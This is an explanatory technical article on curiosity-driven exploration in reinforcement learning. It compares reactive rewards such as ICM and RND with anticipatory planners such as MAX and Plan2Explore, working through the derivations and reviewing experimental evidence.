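# Exploration by planning toward predicted uncertainty in reinforcement learning

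## Reactive and anticipatory exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a screen, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, which maps states to actions, and it learns by changing this policy to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write this sum as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

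Rewards are often rare. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a navigation task based on the game Doom in which the agent earns a single reward, for finding a vest somewhere in nine rooms. Even the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. An agent that moves at random will almost never reach the vest, and until it does it has no reward to learn from. Exploration methods therefore add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself, usually for meeting something new.

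*Reactive* exploration rewards the agent for novelty after the agent has reached it, while *anticipatory* exploration predicts where novelty lies and plans a route there. The argument for anticipatory exploration is that it improves *sample efficiency*, meaning the agent needs less real interaction, counted in environment steps or episodes, to reach a given result.

### World models and two ways to plan

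To look ahead, an agent needs a *world model*, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. After walking through a door in a real environment, an agent must carry on from the other side, but in a model it can return to the same spot and try a different door as often as computing time allows. Moerland and colleagues define a model by this reversibility. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of predicted states that requires no steps in the real environment. When the observations are images, the model usually works on a *latent state*, a compact internal description, because predicting every pixel is hard and mostly unnecessary.

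An agent can plan with such a model by searching. At each real step, it simulates many action sequences in the model, takes the first action of the best one, and searches again from the resulting state. Alternatively, it can train a policy on imagined rollouts and act with that policy. Search always uses the newest model but takes more computation at each step than a trained policy, which becomes outdated as the model changes. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) used both methods, with tree search in a small discrete environment and a trained policy for simulated robots.

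### Two kinds of not knowing

When you move to a new town, you don't know when the bus comes. You can find out by waiting at the stop for a week or by checking the timetable. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that more data removes. But the bus will still be a few minutes early or late depending on traffic, and you can't predict today's delay exactly, however many mornings you have waited. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty. A good explorer seeks out only epistemic uncertainty.

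The most common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is *ensemble disagreement*. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) trains five models of the same environment, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data, and uses the variance of their predictions as the intrinsic reward. The models disagree more where they have less data. After enough tosses of a coin, all five predict the same average, so they agree even though that average never matches the result of a toss. Shyam and colleagues derive a version of this quantity from *information gain*, the amount by which an observation should change the agent's beliefs about how the environment works.

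### ICM and RND

The standard reactive rewards are older and simpler. One of them, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), from the 2017 paper by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, rewards the agent for its own prediction error. If that error were measured in the pixels of the next image, the agent would keep getting rewarded for watching leaves move in a breeze. To avoid this, ICM trains an *inverse model*, a network that predicts which action connected two consecutive states. Doing this well requires features φ that capture what the agent can affect, and encoding the leaves doesn't help. A *forward model* then predicts the features of the next state from the current features and the action. The reward is (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², the squared gap between predicted and actual features times a scaling factor. Computing φ(s′) requires the state the agent has just reached, so ICM in this form cannot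 score a state in advance.

Random network distillation (RND) rewards novelty without modeling dynamics. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train a network on the observations the agent collects to copy the output of a second network, whose weights are random and frozen. The copy is accurate on familiar observations and poor on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the novelty reward. This measure of novelty is rough. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the rate at which the reward fades with repeated visits depends on the details of network training and is not well defined.

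RND was a landmark on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. It reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human. However, most of the runs used 1.97 billion frames of experience, which is more real interaction than any robot could supply.

### Over-commitment, in a corridor

The main criticism of reactive rewards is that they arrive late. The agent finds something new by chance, collects a reward, and trains its policy to go back. Meanwhile its predictor trains on the same data, so the find stops being novel and the policy must unlearn what it has just learned. Shyam and colleagues call this *over-commitment*. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) likewise argue in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* that a curiosity-driven agent seeks out inputs that used to be novel.

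An agent explores a corridor of ten rooms in a row. Every episode starts in room 1 and lasts nine moves, just enough to reach room 10. The agent has passed through rooms 1 to 6 many times, entered room 7 once, and never visited rooms 8, 9 and 10.

The reactive agent earns 1/√n on its nth visit to a room and trains its policy only on what has already happened. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it heads straight for the newest room that has paid it. Beyond that room it has no data, so it goes on or turns back with equal probability, and if it turns back it stays in familiar rooms until the episode ends. A run with typical luck looks like this:

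| Episode | What the reactive agent does | New room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks to room 7 (second visit, 0.71), turns back | none |
| 2 | Walks to room 7 (0.58), goes on into room 8 (1.00), turns back | 8 |
| 3 | Walks to room 8 (0.71), goes on into room 9 (1.00), turns back | 9 |
| 4 | Walks to room 9 (0.71), goes on into room 10 (1.00) | 10 |

The agent fails once on average at each unexplored door, so the three doors take an average of four episodes, or 36 real steps. Its policy has just learned that room 10 gives a reward of 1.00, so the agent will return for rewards of 0.71 and then 0.58 before the policy adjusts.

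The anticipatory agent simulates nine moves to the right and adds up the disagreement of its models. The first six moves cover known ground, where the models agree, and score 0. The seventh goes through a door the agent has never used, and the last two start from rooms it has only predicted. Suppose each of these three moves scores 1. The total is then 3, while any plan that turns back at room 7 scores 0, so the agent walks to the end in a single episode of nine real steps. It then trains its models on the new data, the disagreement about rooms 8 to 10 falls, and its next plan leads elsewhere.

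This factor of four depends heavily on the coin toss. Neural networks generalise, so if moving right has been rewarded in earlier rooms, a policy network will probably prefer it in room 7 as well. If it chooses the far door nine times out of ten, the average drops to one and a third episodes, or 12 steps against 9. Novelty estimates generalise too. When Burda and colleagues trained an RND predictor on some images of a handwritten digit, its error also fell on unseen images of that digit. They note that count-based methods can likewise assign a positive count to an unvisited state that resembles visited ones, and describe the fading rewards of RND as "stepping-stones to nearby novel states". On this view, the agent reaches room 8 by returning to room 7.

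Generalisation can also hurt the anticipatory agent. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta expect their models to agree on unseen states that resemble familiar ones. If the models cannot distinguish room 8 from room 7, their disagreement at the far door is close to zero and the planner has no predicted uncertainty to plan toward, whatever room 8 contains. The difference between reactive and anticipatory exploration is therefore one of degree, and experiments are needed to determine how large it is in practice.

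### The noisy television

The other complaint concerns randomness. If an agent is watching a television showing static, no model can predict the next picture, so the prediction error never falls, and an agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, explain that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find. They tested this by adding a television and a channel-changing action to a nine-room maze. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still found the goal if the run went on long enough.

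The noisy-TV problem can also occur in an ordinary game. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues replaced only their method's exploration reward with one based on the error in predicting the next observation. On Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting agent oscillated between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would see next. Its mean score was 400.

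ICM's features protect it from noise that the agent cannot influence, such as moving leaves. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this protection fails when the agent can influence the noise, for example with a TV remote control. RND avoids random prediction targets because its frozen network always produces the same output for the same input, but a screen that never repeats an image still gives it endless new inputs.

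In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured how much noise hurts exploration in a simple driving task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They added an action that freezes the car and returns random observations. The agent's coverage of the state space fell from 90.9% to 12.8% for prediction error in inverse-model features, from 45.5% to 28.0% for RND, and from 91.2% to 61.0% for ensemble disagreement. Disagreement lost the smallest share of its coverage, but that was still a third. In theory, disagreement should vanish under noise, but only once the models have seen enough of the noise, and collecting that data takes real environment steps.

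One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error, since an agent cannot learn to predict static. The method that Hou and colleagues built on this idea lost only 12.4% of its coverage. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested an early form of the idea in an environment with some noisy cells. This form compares the error on a single sample before and after a model update, and it finished with a higher model error (2.94) than random exploration (2.35). Hou and colleagues prove that the comparison must use the *expected* earlier error, because a single sample can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something. Other researchers keep prediction error but remove its random part once the outcome is known.

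Planning ahead does not by itself solve the problem of noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. *Play* keeps a display of random digits and colours running, under a rule the agent already knows. Inspection is strictly more informative, but every policy that maximises expected surprise picks play, at any discount, and so does every policy that maximises the paper's count-based bonus over 64 steps or more. These are exact optima, so neither better learning nor longer foresight changes the choice. A planner that aimed for predicted surprise would only reach the noise sooner. Undiscounted information gain does not have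 this defect when the set of possible worlds is finite.

### Two separate questions

The labels "reactive" and "active" tend to blur lateness and noise, which are separate problems with different solutions. For any system, it helps to ask whether the agent measures its novelty reward after reaching a state or predicts it beforehand, and whether its policy learns from real experience or from imagined rollouts.

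| | Real experience | Imagined rollouts or search |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured reward** | ICM and RND as first published | RND inside a planning agent |
| **Predicted reward** | Ensemble disagreement with a standard policy learner | MAX, Plan2Explore |

Both mixed cells contain real systems. The disagreement reward of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta needs only the current state and action, so the agent could compute it before moving. In most of their experiments, however, the policy learned from real steps through PPO, a standard algorithm that does no planning. Conversely, *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) gave an RND reward to a version of MuZero, an agent that searches over a learned model. Shyam and colleagues use the second question to distinguish active exploration, whose key feature they consider to be an extra phase of policy training on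 purely imagined data. They compare their system, MAX, with a version that uses the same kind of disagreement reward but learns only from collected experience. Plan2Explore, by Sekar and colleagues, also predicts its reward and trains its policy in imagination.

Almost any intrinsic reward computed from observed transitions can also be computed from predicted ones, because a world model can supply the next state. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, did this for 24 intrinsic rewards, including ICM and RND, in a single agent, DreamerV3. The novelty predictors train on real data and then score imagined rollouts. Across nine settings, the average gain was 20.1% for RND, 19.8% for ensemble disagreement, 17.7% for prediction error and 12.8% for the more elaborate ICM. The supposedly reactive signals therefore did about as well as ensemble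 disagreement, which was designed for planning. Because every method looked ahead, the comparison does not measure the benefit of doing so.

### What a fair test holds fixed

To measure the value of anticipation, an experiment should change the answer to one of the two questions and keep everything else the same, including the learning algorithm, the size of the world model, the starting data, the noise in the environment and the number of real steps. Sekar and colleagues controlled much of this by building all their exploration baselines on one base agent with shared settings. Keller and colleagues also stopped the novelty reward from directly altering the world model's training, so that each reward could affect the model only through the experience the agent gathered.

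The amount of imagined training also belongs on the list, because it can change results without using any real steps. In Craftax, a survival and crafting game, Keller and colleagues trained the task policy for longer inside a frozen world model before it practised in the real game. Increasing this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's play before any practice but worsened how well it adapted afterwards, and 500,000 updates made adaptation much worse.

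The best Craftax agent in that study explored without any task for 5 million real steps, then practised the task for 500,000 steps and scored 15.8. An agent that learned the task from scratch scored 5.9 after the same practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to match the explorer. The paper reports a 6.2-fold saving, but this leaves out the exploration steps. With those included, the explorer used 5.5 million steps to the other agent's 3.1 million. Exploration of this kind saves steps overall only when the agent reuses what it learned, here from about the second task on, if each task saves as much as the first.

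## Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX)

Shyam and colleagues published MAX in 2019. It comes close to such a test because they also ran a version that could not train on imagined rollouts. The theory behind MAX dates from 2011.

### Planning to be surprised

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, asked how an agent should choose its actions to learn about an unknown environment as quickly as possible. Their agent holds a *belief*, which gives a probability to every way the environment might work, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The information gain of an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one, which measures in bits how much the belief has changed. The agent cannot know what it will observe before it acts, but it can calculate an action's *expected information gain* by averaging the gain over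 all the observations it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

Expected gains add up along a plan, so the agent can value an action much as ordinary reinforcement learning does:

q(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[ max over a′ of q(hao, a′) ]

Here h is the history, g(a | h) is the expected gain of action a, and hao is the history after the agent takes a and observes o. Because of the second term, an action that yields little information can be worth taking if it leads to more informative ones. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed lifespan learns the most, on average, by always taking the action with the highest q.

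The addition works only for future gains. Sun and colleagues simulated an agent that estimates the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of its one-step gains rose steadily, but the distance between its current and starting beliefs went up and down because some observations moved the belief back toward its starting point. If an agent receives information gain as a reward after each step, its total reward therefore does not measure what it has learned.

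The exact calculation is infeasible for long plans because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Sun and colleagues therefore keep the agent's belief fixed during planning, ignoring what it would learn from imagined observations. They solve the resulting problem by dynamic programming and plan again after every real step. They prove that the approximate values approach the exact ones as data accumulates, provided that the agent can reach any state from any other.

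The test environment had 60 states, with two clusters of five states with random transitions joined by a corridor of 50 states where every move had a fixed result. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, an agent moving at random had trouble getting through the corridor. A Q-learning agent, which learns action values from real experience, received the information gain of each step as its reward and never left the cluster where it started. It learned all it could about the first corridor moves in a few attempts, so those moves lost their value long before it could reach the other end. An agent that maximised the expected information gain of only its next action travelled between the clusters, but the planner gathered information faster, especially early on.

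This agent kept a table of counts for every transition, which is feasible with 60 states but impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Shyam and colleagues replaced the table with an ensemble of neural networks, so they needed a way to compute expected information gain from the networks' predictions alone.

### Why disagreement equals expected information gain

Suppose the agent is in state s and considers action a. Let t be a candidate model of the environment, p(t) the agent's belief in it, and p(s′ | t) the probability t assigns to the next state s′. The agent's overall prediction p(s′) is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by p(t). The expected information gain u(s, a) then follows in four steps.

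1. By definition, u is the divergence between new and old belief, averaged over next states: u = Σ p(s′) Σ p(t | s′) log [ p(t | s′) / p(t) ], where the outer sum runs over next states and the inner one over models.
2. Bayes' rule gives p(t | s′) = p(s′ | t) p(t) / p(s′). The old belief p(t) can stand here unchanged because choosing an action, before seeing its result, reveals nothing about the environment.
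3. Putting this into the first line cancels the outer p(s′) and leaves u = Σ p(t) Σ p(s′ | t) log [ p(s′ | t) / p(s′) ], with models now in the outer sum.
4. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the expression splits in two. The part with log p(s′ | t) is minus the average entropy of the models' predictions. The part with log p(s′) is the entropy of the average prediction.

The result is

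u(s, a) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Statisticians call this difference the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the predictions. The first step asked for a new belief for every possible next state, while the last line needs only what the models predict now. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the derivation and explain why planners need this form: an agent can compute the actual gain only in retrospect, after it has seen the next state and updated its belief.

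With two equally credible models and two possible outcomes, the arithmetic is short:

| Model A | Model B | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 bit | 0.73 bit | 0.15 bit |

In the top row, each model assigns probability 1 to a different outcome, so one observation shows which model is right. In the middle row, both models give each outcome a probability of one half. The outcome is just as unpredictable as in the top row, but observing it would not favour either model.

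Recomputing the bottom row with Bayes' rule checks the derivation, because both methods must give the same number. The first outcome has probability 0.7 and would raise the belief in model A from 0.5 to 0.64, an information gain of 0.06 bit. The second has probability 0.3 and would lower that belief to 0.17, a gain of 0.35 bit. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.15 bit.

Caron and colleagues show the difference between the top two rows in a small regression problem where one region is noisier than the rest. Although an ensemble had plenty of data from the noisy region, the entropy of its overall prediction peaked there, while the expected information gain stayed low.

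### Continuous states

For a robot, each network predicts the next state as a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a covariance Σ that describes the noise it expects. The average of several Gaussians is a mixture, and the entropy of a mixture has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues therefore replace ordinary entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln ∫ p(x)² dx. Squaring a mixture produces products of pairs of Gaussians, and each of these has an exact integral. The utility becomes the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*:

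u = −ln [ (1/N²) Σ D(i, j) ] − (1/N) Σ ½ ln |Σᵢ| − (d/2) ln 2

N is the number of networks and d is the number of state dimensions. The first sum runs over all pairs of networks, and D(i, j) = |Σᵢ + Σⱼ|^(−½) · exp(−½ Δᵀ(Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two means.

For two networks, one state dimension and a shared noise variance σ², the formula simplifies to ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)). As in the two-outcome case, it is 0 when the means coincide and rises toward ln 2 (1 bit) as the distance Δ between them grows. If the means are 2 apart, the utility is 0.55 bit when the networks predict noise with a standard deviation of 1, and less than 0.01 bit when they predict a standard deviation of 10. The variance reward that Pathak and colleagues proposed in the same year depends only on the means, so it is the same in both cases.

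Taking predicted noise into account can also misdirect exploration. In a fully deterministic environment, the agent could waste effort on making tiny predicted variances match. Shyam and colleagues therefore added a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that moves every variance toward a fixed upper bound. They used λ = 0.1 in all their continuous experiments, which gave the bound 90% of the weight in each adjusted variance, so the utility depended mostly on how far apart the means were.

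### The algorithm

MAX alternates between planning in the ensemble and acting in the real environment:

1. The agent takes some random actions and trains the networks on the transitions it has seen.
2. It sets up an *exploration MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem: states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. This one has the states and actions of the real environment and starts from the agent's current state, but its reward is u. For every imagined transition, the agent picks one network at random and draws the next state from that network's prediction.
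3. It finds a policy that earns as much u as possible in the exploration MDP.
4. It acts with that policy in the real environment, adds what happens to its data, retrains the networks and goes back to step 2.

Step 3 can use any solver. In the discrete environment, MAX used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible futures and extends the promising ones. For the robots, it trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

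The paper's plots illustrate this loop with a car too weak to drive straight up the side of a valley. The agent received no outside reward. In its first exploration episode, it rocked the car back and forth until the car had enough speed to reach the top, which traced a spiral through the space of positions and speeds. In later episodes, it traced new spirals through the gaps between the earlier ones, where the networks' predictions still disagreed.

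### The chain

The first experiment used a chain of 50 states. The agent starts next to the left end, and each action moves it one state left or right. An episode lasts 59 steps. In about half of the states, chosen at random, the two actions swap their effects, so "always go right" does not work and the agent must learn each state separately. With two actions per state, there are 100 transitions to discover. MAX used only three small networks. After three episodes of random actions, it planned with tree search at every step.

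MAX had seen every transition after about 15 episodes, or some 900 real steps. Two baselines had seen 40% of them after 60 episodes, about 3,500 steps. Shyam and colleagues describe MAX as at least ten times as efficient. The curves directly show only that the baselines needed more than four times as many episodes, since neither came near full coverage before the experiment ended.

Both baselines build on DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the long-term reward of each action. *Exploration Bonus DQN* adds a bonus for every transition the agent tries for the first time. *Bootstrapped DQN* keeps ten value estimates and follows a randomly chosen one in each episode, so the agent visits places that one of them overrates. The researchers gave the baselines a fair test. They computed the bonus from an exact table of past transitions, the best possible novelty detector, and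 ranked each method's settings by how well it explored. They also searched about 4,300 and 2,100 settings for the baselines, against 800 for MAX.

The comparison is still a weak test of anticipation. The chain gives a reward of 0.001 at its left end and 1 at its right end, and DQN agents are trained to maximize reward. MAX ignored the reward, and the experiment scored all agents on coverage. The baselines also lacked a world model. Their lower coverage therefore combines the effects of pursuing reward, lacking a model and lacking foresight, and the experiment does not separate them.

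Shyam and colleagues then turned the left end of the chain, one step from the start, into a *stochastic trap*: whatever the agent does there, it stays or leaves with equal probability. Like the fair coin in the table, the trap should in theory have zero utility. MAX did explore the whole chain, but more slowly. Networks trained on only a few transitions from the trap do not all predict a probability of 0.5. If one predicts 0.7 and another 0.4, the utility is still 0.07 bit. This false signal is near the start, while the transitions the agent has yet to learn are far to the right. Ensemble disagreement may have lost coverage in the noisy driving task of Hou and colleagues for the same reason.

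### Ant Maze and Half Cheetah

The robot experiments used simulated robots and added a little random noise to every state. In Ant Maze, a four-legged robot starts at one end of a U-shaped corridor, and the score is the share of the maze it has visited. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner explores without a task. To test whether this exploration produced a useful world model, the researchers trained policies for running and flipping every 2,000 steps, using the data collected so far and imagined rollouts, then measured how well each policy performed.

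MAX, which here had 32 networks, faced three variants that each lack one or more of its parts, as well as random actions:

| Method | What it rewards | Trains its policy in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | Jensen–Rényi divergence | Yes |
| TVAX (trajectory variance active exploration) | Variance across sampled trajectories | Yes |
| JDRX (Jensen–Rényi divergence reactive exploration) | Jensen–Rényi divergence | No |
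| PERX (prediction error reactive exploration) | Average prediction error of the ensemble | No |

In Ant Maze, MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, or 12,000 real steps, while the two reactive methods were about halfway. TVAX was faster than the reactive methods but slower than MAX. Shyam and colleagues attribute TVAX's slower exploration to its reward, trajectory variance, which mixes noise with lack of knowledge. PERX did poorly because of the noise. In Half Cheetah, data from random actions was enough for learning to run. Flipping was harder to discover, and the methods that trained in imagination learned it better than the reactive ones.

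### What JDRX isolates

JDRX is the most informative of these baselines. It uses the same ensemble, utility, policy learner and settings as MAX, collects its own data without a task, and also recomputes the utility of past transitions with the newest networks. It lacks only the phase in which the policy trains on rollouts from the exploration MDP, so its policy can learn only from states the robot has visited, even though JDRX could compute the utility of others. Differences in the novelty measure, the robot's body or the task therefore cannot explain why MAX reaches the end of the maze when JDRX is halfway.

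Both methods also relearn their policies from scratch every 25 real steps. Because JDRX starts again with updated rewards, it doesn't have to unlearn old preferences, the over-commitment problem that Shyam and colleagues criticize in reactive methods. Most of JDRX's deficit must therefore have another cause.

MAX's advantage over JDRX may come from foresight, but it may also come from the amount of training. After each restart, every method made 100 SAC updates on real experience. JDRX stopped there, with a policy that had barely moved from its random starting weights. MAX went on to train on 50 imagined episodes of 50 steps with 128 parallel actors, which comes to 320,000 imagined steps if every actor ran all the episodes. The experiment shows that imagined training saved real steps compared with very little training, but Shyam and colleagues did not run a version of JDRX that received as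 many updates on real data. The practical conclusion still holds for someone who wants to save robot time, because a world model makes this much extra training possible without overusing a small set of real transitions. The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent gained by looking ahead to places it had not been.

TVAX beat JDRX even though it used a cruder reward, but it had extra training that JDRX lacked. This supports the same reading, that the planning method mattered more than the uncertainty measure in these environments.

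Within the year, Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues (2019), in *Receding Horizon Curiosity*, compared MAX with their own planner, RHC, on three classic control problems (a car in a valley, a pendulum and a pole on a cart). MAX learned better models than SAC agents rewarded for prediction error or for information gain after the fact, and those agents did no better than random actions. RHC, which optimises one whole sequence of actions for each episode using a much simpler model whose uncertainty has an exact formula, did better still. Its lead over MAX deserves some caution, because the researchers judged all the collected data by training the kind of model that RHC uses, and RHC had chosen its data to suit that model.

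### Loops, cost and the unsolved maze

Shyam and colleagues name three weaknesses, the most interesting of which is that MAX sometimes plans loops. Their derivation assumes that a transition's value stays the same throughout a plan, although the networks would learn most of what there is to know about it the first time the agent makes it. Suppose the agent plans six moves and every unexplored transition scores 1. Going back and forth through one unexplored door scores 6, while taking one familiar step and then five new ones scores 5. The planner therefore chooses the door, even though the agent would learn about only two transitions there instead of five. In the chain, the agent did plan loops between pairs of uncertain states.

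MAX takes the same shortcut as Sun and colleagues and keeps the agent's belief fixed while planning. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks with the square of the smallest number of observations the agent has for any action, so it is loosest at the beginning, when exploration matters most. Planning again after each step limits the effect of this error, and MAX did so in the chain experiment. In the simulated robot experiments, it kept the same policy for 25 steps, which is long enough to carry out a loop.

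*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting the same uncertainty twice, using a method that scales to neural networks. Its reward for a step starts from the ensemble disagreement at that step and subtracts the part that earlier steps in the same imagined rollout already account for. It finds this part by comparing the pattern of disagreement among the networks at different steps. If network 3 overshoots and network 5 undershoots in the same way at two steps, the later step adds little. Suppose the disagreement is 1 at both steps and the allowance for noise is 0.1. The quantity inside the reward's logarithm is then 1.1 at the first step. At the second step, it falls to 0.19 if the pattern repeats exactly but stays at 1.1 if the pattern is unrelated.

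Joseph and colleagues compared their method with Plan2Explore, which has the same flaw as MAX, but not with MAX itself. Both methods used the same world model and ensemble design. In a grid world with a row of rooms, the corrected reward led to about ten times as many completed episodes. In a maze for a four-legged robot, removing the correction slowed the agent down. The advantage vanished in a manipulation task with few configurations to discover, where Plan2Explore reached full coverage first. Joseph and colleagues also point out that a small ensemble limits how much information the agent can gain. If the agent's belief consists of M networks, it can only learn which of them is right, which gives at most log₂ M bits. That is 1.6 bits for the three networks in the chain and 5 bits for the 32 in the robot experiments. A single observation can provide all of this information and leave the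 rest of a plan without reward. When they left out the part of their method that works around this limit, coverage of the maze stopped growing early in training.

The second weakness is computation. Schultheis and colleagues timed 20 episodes of each control problem on the same processor:

| | Car in the valley | Pendulum | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 9.49 hours | 11.17 hours | 5.84 hours |
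| RHC | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| SAC with prediction error | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The pendulum run covers 160 seconds of simulated motion. MAX spent most of the 11 hours repeatedly solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and used each solution for only a few steps. Large ensembles require still more computation. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) observes that a robot's perception model often fills a whole graphics processor, so an ensemble of 32 would need 32 of them. MAX uses more computation to save real steps, which makes sense for a fragile robot but not for a fast simulator.

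Although the robot reached the end of the maze, Shyam and colleagues could not use the collected data to train policies for tasks in Ant Maze. None of the methods succeeded, even with larger networks and longer training. They attribute this partly to prediction errors that accumulate over long rollouts. The maze result is therefore only about coverage, and the evidence that MAX's exploration helps with a downstream task comes from Half Cheetah, mainly from the flipping task.

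### What later work kept

Later papers reused MAX's divergence without the rest of its system. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) keeps the Jensen–Rényi divergence but drops the exploration policy. Instead, a controller that plans a short way ahead at every step includes the divergence in the task's cost function, so the robot explores while doing the task. Some variants in *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) keep the divergence but estimate it from one network instead of an ensemble, either by switching off random units at prediction time or by fitting a Gaussian around some of the trained weights. The paper's baselines are PERX and MAX with 32 networks.

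Caron and colleagues kept the most of MAX in their framework, PTS-BE, which also trains a policy on imagined rollouts and rewards it with expected information gain, to which it can add the task's reward. MAX first trains each policy on the agent's real transitions, whereas PTS-BE uses only imagined data. PTS-BE also allows other probabilistic models in place of the ensemble and accounts for uncertainty about the task's reward. Caron and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the belief and the noise, that the information gain goes to zero as data accumulates. Shyam and colleagues had not proved this for MAX, and other work provides stronger guarantees.

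MAX planned in states such as joint angles and positions. It scored poorly when Sekar and colleagues adapted it to camera images for comparison with Plan2Explore.

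## Plan2Explore and planning from images

A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, far more than a list of joint angles. Every network in MAX's ensemble predicts the complete next state, which would take too much computation with images. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) instead uses one large world model to compress the images and simulate rollouts, and five small networks that only score the simulated steps.

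The agent first explores without a task and builds its world model from what it sees. It then receives a reward function, such as one based on running speed, and must solve this downstream task with no further interaction (zero-shot) or with a little practice (few-shot).

### Disagreement as a reward

Plan2Explore takes its reward from a 2019 paper in which Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta rewarded an agent for the variance of five models' predictions. The idea comes from active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. One established method trains a committee of classifiers and requests labels for the examples on which they disagree most. This choice doesn't require knowing the labels, and the disagreement reward can likewise be computed without observing the next state.

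Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tested how noise affects the reward in an environment built from pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough data there is nothing more to learn in either case, so a good reward should fall equally low for both. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. In a 3D maze, agents trained with either reward did about equally well until the researchers added a television whose channel the agent could change, after which the disagreement agent did better.

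Two other ways of using several predictions worked less well in Atari games. One switched off random units in a single network to get varied predictions. The other kept the ensemble but rewarded variance in the size of the models' errors. If the true value is 0 and two models predict 1 and −1, their errors are the same size, so the variance is zero even though the models disagree.

Because the reward does not depend on the unknown next state, the agent can calculate how a small change in its action would change the reward. It can then adjust its policy directly toward more disagreement, without trying actions to see what reward they earn. In a simulation where a robot arm had to find a single object on a table, this made learning about ten times as fast as trial and error with the same reward.

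A real robot arm then chose among about 1.6 million actions, with 16 grasping angles and 16 pushing angles at each of 224 × 224 positions. After 700 interactions, it touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions. An agent that learned from prediction error by trial and error touched them in 1% of its attempts, but it differed from the arm's system in both reward and learning method.

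This direct method looked only one step ahead. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta describe how to extend it by feeding each prediction back into the models, but leave that for future work because long predictions from images were still hard to learn. Plan2Explore makes this extension with a different kind of world model.

### One world model and five small predictors

The world model comes from PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans from images. An encoder reduces each image to an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers. A recurrent network then produces the latent state from the embedding and a memory it carries from step to step. The memory is necessary because a single image does not show how fast a body is moving.

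The model can compute the next latent state in two ways. The *posterior* uses the next image, while the *prior* predicts from the current state and action alone. Training brings the prior close to the posterior, so the model can later predict latent states without images. A decoder that rebuilds each image from the latent state keeps the state informative.

Alongside this model, Sekar and colleagues train five predictors with different starting weights. Each is a small network that takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next embedding. The intrinsic reward is the variance of the predictions:

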